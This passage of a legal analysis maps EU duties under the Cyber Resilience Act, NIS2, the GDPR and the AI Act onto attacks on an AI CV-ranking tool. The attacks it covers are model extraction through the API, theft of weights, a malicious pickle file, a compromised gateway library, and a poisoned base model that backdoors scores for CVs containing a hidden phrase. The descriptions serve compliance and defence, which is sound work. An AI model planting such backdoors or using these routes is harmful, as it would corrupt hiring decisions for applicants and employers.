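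The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's "top-level dependencies", the components it uses directly. A list that met only this minimum would have left out LiteLLM for any product that used it only through another package. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, but authorities can ask for it.

After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities in the product and its components without delay, normally free of charge, for at least five years or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If the vendor finds a flaw in its PDF library, it must tell the maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written. Orrick explains that the vendor doesn't become responsible for the library's compliance with the CRA. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual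 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The reporting duty since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Unlike the other duties, this one already covers older products. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems.

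This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, which makes it much wider than the one in California's SB 53. It began too late to cover the March compromise of LiteLLM. But a manufacturer whose product included version 1.107.0, the malicious release of 21 October 2026, would have had to report it even if no customer had lost anything.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer submits the reports through an online platform to ENISA and a national incident response team, and must also warn affected users. Authorities can't fine micro and small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

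The term "becoming aware" allows some time for investigation. Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance interprets it the same way as the European guidelines on personal data breaches, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised data. One strange log entry would not normally be enough to start the reporting period.

The CRA's reporting duty covers only some thefts of weights. If an intruder exploited a flaw in the installed ranking tool to copy its weights from an employer's server, the vendor would have to report the flaw. If the intruder copied them from the vendor's training computers instead, the vendor would probably not have to report the theft, because it would not weaken the product that customers use.

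### What the law asks of open-source projects

The volunteer who maintains the PDF library has no duties under the CRA. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the CRA generally doesn't cover code that people share on public repositories without commercial intent. Under Recital 20, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself amount to supplying it on the market, so PyPI and Hugging Face don't take on a distributor's duties for every file that their users upload.

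The CRA has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities cannot fine it. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a paid and a free version of its software has a steward's duties for the free one. The company behind LiteLLM is probably in this position.

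When stewards must start reporting is less clear. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes their duty alongside that of manufacturers, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The page's wording fits the law better, because the stewards' duty comes from Article 24, which is not among the provisions that apply early. The duty therefore probably begins in December 2027, which would be too late to have covered either of LiteLLM's compromises, in March and October 2026.

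### Meeting the AI Act's requirement through the CRA

If the vendor's installed tool is both a CRA product and a high-risk AI system, Article 12 of the CRA lets the vendor use CRA compliance to satisfy the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. The product and the vendor's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must both meet the CRA's security requirements. The vendor's EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The vendor still has to meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

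Because of the condition about the declaration, a vendor can't satisfy the AI Act by securing its ordinary software and ignoring its model. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the risk assessment to consider attempts to change the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and any relevant risks to fundamental rights.

Article 12 also leaves the vendor to work out what Article 15 requires, including whether the vendor must prevent model theft. Recital 51 does not mention confidentiality attacks. However, the CRA separately requires vendors to protect confidential data, so a vendor that uses this route would probably have to consider theft anyway.

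The conformity assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, under which the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system. Some products that the CRA classes as "important" or "critical" must follow the CRA's stricter procedures for cybersecurity. A biometric access reader that is also a high-risk AI system could be one of them.

The vendor of a purely hosted ranking tool cannot rely on Article 12 of the CRA, because the tool isn't a product under that law. The vendor has to show in some other way that its servers and ordinary software are secure, and the draft standard prEN 18282 probably won't help with that. The Commission has said it may publish more guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact.

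### Are model weights software?

The CRA's rules on third-party parts apply to "components", which it defines as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic system. Weights are not hardware, so they can be components only if they are software. The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic system "which consists of computer code". According to the European Commission's March draft, computer code can generally mean machine code (the instructions a processor executes) or source code (the instructions people write in a programming language).

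Weights fit neither description, because they are numbers that a program reads and multiplies, and the processor never executes them. The CRA's security requirements also mention "data" separately from "commands, programs and configuration", so the legislators apparently did not regard everything that affects a program's behaviour as code. That broader reading would also classify a table of tax rates as software.

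However, this distinction can depend on a trivial choice by a programmer. In the simplest ranking tool, weights such as the 0.4 for each year of experience are part of the source code if the programmer types them into the program, but only data if the program reads them from a separate file. Every applicant gets the same score either way. In a language model, the weights determine far more of the product's behaviour than the code that runs them. A court that wanted to include the weights could cite the CRA's aim of improving security "throughout supply chains" and the word "generally" in the draft guidance.

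The narrow reading is probably correct for weights alone, since the broad one requires a very loose definition of "computer code". But model repositories often contain more than weights. A bundled Python script is clearly code, and a chat template probably is too. A pickle file arguably counts because it contains instructions, whereas a safetensors file contains only data. On the narrow reading, the CRA's component rules would therefore cover the files that can run an attacker's commands on a computer, but not a backdoor in the weights.

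If weights are not a component, the vendor may leave its base model out of the bill of materials, which would still list the library that loads the model. If researchers later found a backdoor in that model, nobody could identify the affected products by searching bills of materials. The vendor would also have no specific duty under Article 13(5) to check the weights before using them, or under Article 13(6) to tell the model's maker about a backdoor it found.

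The vendor still could not ignore a poisoned model, because the CRA requires appropriate security for the whole product. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product, whichever part it comes from, so a phrase that gives any CV a perfect score counts as one.

Classifying weights as data has the advantage of addressing theft more clearly than Article 15(5) does. Where the risk assessment shows that it is relevant, the product must protect the confidentiality and integrity of stored data, "personal or other", for example by encrypting it. This seems to cover copying or altering the weight files of an installed tool.

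Other rules and tools can make up for the incomplete bill of materials. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe any third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider used them. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also list models and datasets. A vendor should list its base model regardless of whether the CRA requires it, because adding one entry takes little work and could save days of searching after an attack.

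### Supplier risk and incidents under NIS2

The NIS2 directive of 2022 regulates organisations rather than products. It covers companies and public bodies in sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure, but most only if they have at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Member states implement NIS2 through national laws, which differ in their details.

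Article 21 requires these organisations to manage risks to the computer systems they use, including risks from direct suppliers and service providers. They must consider each supplier's vulnerabilities and security practices, including how it develops software. A hospital group that used the hosted ranking tool would therefore need to ask the vendor how it protects CVs, checks its packages and responds to break-ins. The maker of the base model is not the hospital's direct supplier, so the hospital would normally have to rely on the vendor to check it. These questions matter most when the vendor is too small for NIS2 to cover, because the customer can use the contract to impose security requirements that the directive does not.

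Article 23 of NIS2 requires covered organisations to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The definition of an incident includes compromising the confidentiality of any stored data, so the theft of stored weights counts as an incident whether or not weights are software.

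For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 gives more precise criteria. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets, or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Weights that a company keeps secret are usually trade secrets. If the ranking tool's vendor had 60 employees and counted as a cloud provider, it would probably have to report a theft of its weights within 24 hours, even if the thief never used them.

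This is probably the clearest duty in EU law for an ordinary company to report model theft. Oddly, though, a vendor that took no reasonable steps to protect its weights has no trade secret in them, so it would have to report the theft only if the incident met another criterion, such as the one for financial loss.

### When a stolen model contains personal data

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Malware that copied CVs from the ranking tool's memory would clearly cause one. Theft of the weights would cause one only if the weights contain personal data.

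The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract data about the people in its training set, either directly from the model or through queries. Authorities decide case by case and have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

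In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued instead that language models do not store personal data, because their weights record only relationships between fragments of text. But models sometimes reproduce names and contact details from their training data word for word. If an attacker can extract an applicant's address from a model, it makes little difference to the applicant how the model stored it. The Board's test is better because it depends on what people can extract.

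Under that test, stealing the simplest ranking tool would not be a personal data breach, since no one could learn anything about an applicant from its three numbers. But if a thief could recover someone's work history or details of an illness from a language model fine-tuned on thousands of old applications, copying its weights would probably be a breach. The vendor could not call the model anonymous just because its API filters out names, since under the Opinion, authorities should also consider unintended access by outsiders.

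Extraction through the API can also cause a breach if the answers disclose training data. Distilling the ranking tool would not normally be a breach if a competitor only submits invented CVs and collects their scores, because the competitor learns nothing about real applicants.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. If a model contains personal data, the company responsible for it must therefore guard the weights, even if Article 15 of the AI Act does not cover theft. The duty is meant to protect the people whose data the model contains, so its strictness depends on what a thief could learn about them, not on what the model cost.

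After a breach, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the authority. When a vendor scores CVs on an employer's behalf, the employer is usually the controller, and the vendor must tell the employer about the breach without undue delay. But a vendor that trains its own product on old applications is probably the controller for that training, and would itself have to notify the authority. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them as well. This could be difficult, because nobody can list everything a model has memorised. The GDPR allows a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

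The three reporting duties can overlap:

| | CRA | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturer | Covered organisation | Controller |
| What they report | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Significant incidents | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Next deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | None fixed; missing details can follow in stages |
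| Final report | 14 days after a fix, or one month after the 72-hour notification of an incident | One month after the 72-hour notification | None fixed |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. Governments were still negotiating the wider proposal in mid-2026. A compromise text from that time would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR (Council of the European Union, 2026).

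### Voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care

Two voluntary texts cover AI supply chains more directly than these laws do. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is based on a British government code of practice. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, one of which concerns the supply chain. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release and keep records of where their training data came from. If they offer an API, they need controls against attacks through it, such as limits on how fast customers can send queries.

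NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. For example, an organisation's inventory should include models and datasets, and its supplier checks should cover the origin of data. The profile also covers the use of AI in cyber defence and by attackers. It suggests priorities but doesn't set requirements, so it is more useful than the ETSI standard to a company that is deciding what to do first. The ETSI standard is easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a company published its hashes.

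Neither text is binding or gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act or the CRA, but a regulator could still use them to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. NIS2 requires organisations to consider the state of the art and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards, so an authority would have good grounds to refer to the ETSI standard. The GDPR also refers to the state of the art. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. A company could cite its use of the ETSI standard as part of that proof, though a company that had ignored the standard could still win by showing that its own measures were suitable.

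In a US negligence case, a court can also treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care, but following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few other owners carried them. Ohio law gives companies more certainty by providing a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The AI profile could help a company show how it had applied that framework to its models, although a court would probably give a preliminary draft less weight than a finished text.

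The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes a kind of harm listed in the directive, such as injury or property damage, even if they took reasonable care. An applicant who lost only a job opportunity because of a backdoor in the tool that ranked applicants would need to rely on another law.

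## One hiring system and five attacks: which duties apply

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool is a European company with 60 employees and an annual turnover of €12 million. It fine-tuned an open-weight model on several thousand old job applications and runs the fine-tuned model on its own server, behind an open-source gateway library. A clothing retailer with a turnover of €2 billion sends in its applicants' CVs and gets back scores. The base model is too weak to count as a model with systemic risk. The vendor launched the tool in January 2028, so the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply in full. All five attacks happen later that year.

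Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that a company that builds someone else's model into a recruitment tool is responsible for the finished tool's compliance. Most of the duties therefore fall on the vendor.

### Fines and reports under the AI Act

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, the vendor can be fined at most €360,000, or 3% of its turnover, for breaching Article 15, because the alternative limit of €15 million applies only to larger companies. The retailer can be fined up to €60 million for breaching its own duties as a deployer. When setting a fine, the authority considers how many people the breach affected, whether the company was negligent, whether it reported the breach itself, and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same conduct.

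The general laws make no such allowance for smaller companies. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for poor security, and NIS2 requires member states to set a maximum of at least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover for a company like the vendor. In both cases the higher figure applies. For the same break-in, a data protection authority could in theory fine the vendor almost 28 times as much as an AI Act authority could, although any fine has to be proportionate.

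*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The European Union did not postpone Article 73 when it postponed the other rules for high-risk systems. But the article that classifies hiring tools as high-risk applies only from December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no effect on them before then.

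Article 73 is not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million limit. If the vendor reports late, the penalty depends on its member state's rules. The list does include the deployer's duties, so the retailer could be fined up to €60 million for not telling the vendor about a serious incident.

### A rival copies the ranker through its API

A rival opens an account, submits 50,000 invented CVs and trains its own model on the scores. The vendor has a duty to guard against this only if Article 15 covers model extraction, which no court has decided. Article 15 does cover this attack under the middle reading, because a copy of the model would help applicants cheat. Query limits on each account and some monitoring for suspicious queries would probably be enough to meet the duty.

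The other laws help the vendor even less. NIS2 may not apply, because it protects the confidentiality of the vendor's data, and the rival received only scores that the vendor had sold it. The GDPR doesn't apply to data about invented applicants.

The vendor probably doesn't have to report the theft to anyone. The theft could fall under Article 73 only as serious harm to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the vendor's model still ranks CVs as well as before. The vendor can sue the rival for breach of contract, but could itself be fined up to €360,000 if an authority decides that Article 15 covers extraction and that the vendor's precautions were inadequate.

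### An intruder copies the fine-tuned weights

The duty is much firmer when an intruder breaks into the server and copies the weight files, but it comes from NIS2. A vendor that counts as a cloud provider had to secure the server, and it must warn the national authorities within 24 hours if the weights were a trade secret. Article 15 may also apply, but its wording fits this attack less well than it fits extraction.

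If someone could extract applicants' details from the weights, the vendor would probably also have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. That is very little time to find out what the model has memorised, so the vendor should test for this before launch.

The theft might also be a serious incident under the AI Act. The definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. The draft guidance counts only significant, large-scale interference with those rights, but a theft involving personal data about several thousand applicants might qualify. The main objection is that the incident has to lead to the breach of the law, and here the breach was probably the vendor's poor security, which would have led to the incident. A regulator would probably accept that objection.

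### A downloaded model file runs malicious code

The vendor upgrades to a newer base model by downloading a compressed copy from an account it doesn't know. The copy is a pickle file, and when the server loads it, a program hidden inside copies the server's passwords and the CVs of 9,000 of the retailer's applicants.

This is the clearest case under the GDPR. Both the retailer, as controller, and the vendor had to keep these CVs secure. The vendor must tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer then has 72 hours to notify the authority and may have to warn the applicants. NIS2 also required the vendor to secure its server and check what it installed. The vendor would have trouble defending loading an unknown pickle file on a machine that held real CVs, when it could have tested the file on an empty one.

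Article 15 is less certain to apply because the ranking did not change, but the attacker did run a program on the tool's server, which arguably altered the tool's use. The argument for reporting the theft under Article 73 is the same as for the stolen weights, and is open to the same objection.

An AI Act authority might find it easier to fine the vendor under Article 25(4), because the vendor has no written agreement with the model's supplier. An inspector could establish this breach just by asking to see the agreement. The maximum fine is again €360,000. The European Commission's *Article 25* page says the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers, but these don't help if the supplier is an anonymous account.

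### An attacker compromises the gateway library

The vendor's server automatically installs a malicious version of the gateway library, which copies every key and password it can find but, as far as the vendor can tell, no CVs.

NIS2 covers this attack because it requires the vendor to manage risks from the software it depends on. The GDPR's security duty also covers it, since every CV passes through the gateway. A vendor that had pinned the library's version and used short-lived keys would have a good defence under both laws, but one that installed every new release within minutes would not. Article 15 covers this attack least well, because the scores are unchanged and its list does not include compromised packages.

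The vendor must quickly find out what the stolen keys gave access to. If the attacker used one to read the CV database, the vendor has to tell the retailer, and the 72-hour deadline applies. Under NIS2, the vendor must send a warning within 24 hours if the theft could cost it more than €500,000, which is possible if the keys give access to expensive hosted models.

The library's maintainers are best placed to stop the attack, but the Cyber Resilience Act gives them only a steward's light duties, or none if they are volunteers.

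### The base model favours CVs with a hidden phrase

Article 15 clearly covers a backdoor that gives a near-perfect score to any CV that contains a certain phrase, but the vendor did not necessarily break the law by missing it. An authority would probably look at which tests the vendor ran, where it got the model, and whether recruiters saw enough information to notice a strange score.

Suppose a recruiter at the retailer does notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, if the retailer, as deployer, has reason to think that the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If the vendor doesn't reply within another 24 hours, the retailer must take over the vendor's reporting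 duties.

The draft guidance gives a similar example, in which a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Under the guidance, the harm can also be indirect, as when an employer considers only the candidates who pass the system's first check. But the hidden phrase favours anyone who knows it, and EU discrimination law doesn't protect people for not knowing a phrase. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the phrase had spread mainly among men, so that women lost interviews. Scale also matters, since one distorted shortlist probably wouldn't require a report, but a year of them at 40 employers might. The vendor can send an incomplete report first, so when in doubt it should probably report.

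Before it tells the authority, the vendor must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. The vendor should therefore take the tool offline and keep an untouched copy rather than overwrite the poisoned weights with clean ones. Even if this isn't a serious incident, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct a tool that breaks the rules and to tell its customers. If people's rights are at risk, the vendor must also tell the authority.

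NIS2 and the GDPR both protect the integrity of data, and a false score arguably compromises it. But the server is working normally, and the publisher of a free model may not count as the vendor's "direct supplier" under NIS2.

### The five attacks compared

The table shows whether each law required the vendor to guard against each attack. The Article 73 column shows whether the vendor had to report it.

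| Attack | AI Act, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | NIS2 | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through the API | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copying the weight files | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Malicious model file | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
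| Compromised gateway library | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hidden phrase | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |

### If the tool is installed software

If the retailer runs the tool on its own server, 12 of the 30 cells change. The tool becomes a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, which then covers every attack except copying through the API. Coverage of that attack becomes arguable, because the Act protects stored data and the rival copies only the model's behaviour.

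The whole NIS2 column changes to "not covered", because that law generally doesn't cover clothing retailers or companies that sell software without running a service. The GDPR cells for the malicious file and the gateway library also change to "not covered" for the vendor, because the retailer now holds the CVs and has to secure them.

The practical difference is clearest with the hidden phrase. Once an applicant has used it, it is an actively exploited vulnerability, and the vendor must send a warning within 24 hours even if nobody's fundamental rights are at stake. The vendor's maximum fine also rises from €360,000 under the AI Act to €15 million under the Cyber Resilience Act.

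### If the base model is closed and has systemic risk

Now suppose the vendor rents a leading closed model, which the developer fine-tunes for the vendor and keeps on its own servers. The vendor no longer downloads a model, so the malicious file no longer belongs in the table.

Two cells in the Article 55 column change, but the duties fall on the developer. Copying the weight files becomes "covered". Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently failed to protect its model, and must take any commitments under the Code of Practice into account. The hidden phrase becomes "arguable". Under the Code, developers should check their training data for tampering, but a rigged CV ranking is hardly a systemic risk. The other two cells stay the same because skill at ranking CVs isn't dangerous enough for Article 55, and a key stolen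 from the gateway gives the thief the vendor's account, not the model.

The vendor's duties don't change, but it has less evidence that it has met them. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, treat recruitment tools built on other companies' general-purpose models as an especially hard case. Secrecy about closed models makes it harder. The vendor can test such a model from outside but can't inspect the weights for signs of a backdoor or find out who had access to the training data.

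If the developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority. The developer would report serious incidents to the AI Office, which could fine it under the €15 million or 3% limit for any breach of the Act, including a late report.

### If the vendor is in California

The duties stay the same if the vendor moves to California but still serves the European retailer. The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU "irrespective of whether those providers are established" there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). NIS2 also covers foreign cloud providers that offer services in the EU. The retailer remains bound by the GDPR and has to impose its security requirements on the vendor by contract. California's SB 53 would not apply to the vendor, because its revenue is far below $500 million and it has not trained a frontier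 model.

If the vendor sells only to employers in California and nobody uses its scores in the EU, every cell becomes "not covered". California's own data breach laws would replace part of the GDPR column. They require reasonable security and notice to affected residents, but only for certain kinds of data, such as social security numbers and medical information. Most CVs contain neither, so there would be at best an arguable case that these laws cover the theft of 9,000 CVs. State rules on automated hiring target discrimination, so they would cover the hidden phrase only if it put a protected group at a disadvantage. The vendor would have no clear duty to stop anyone from copying its model.
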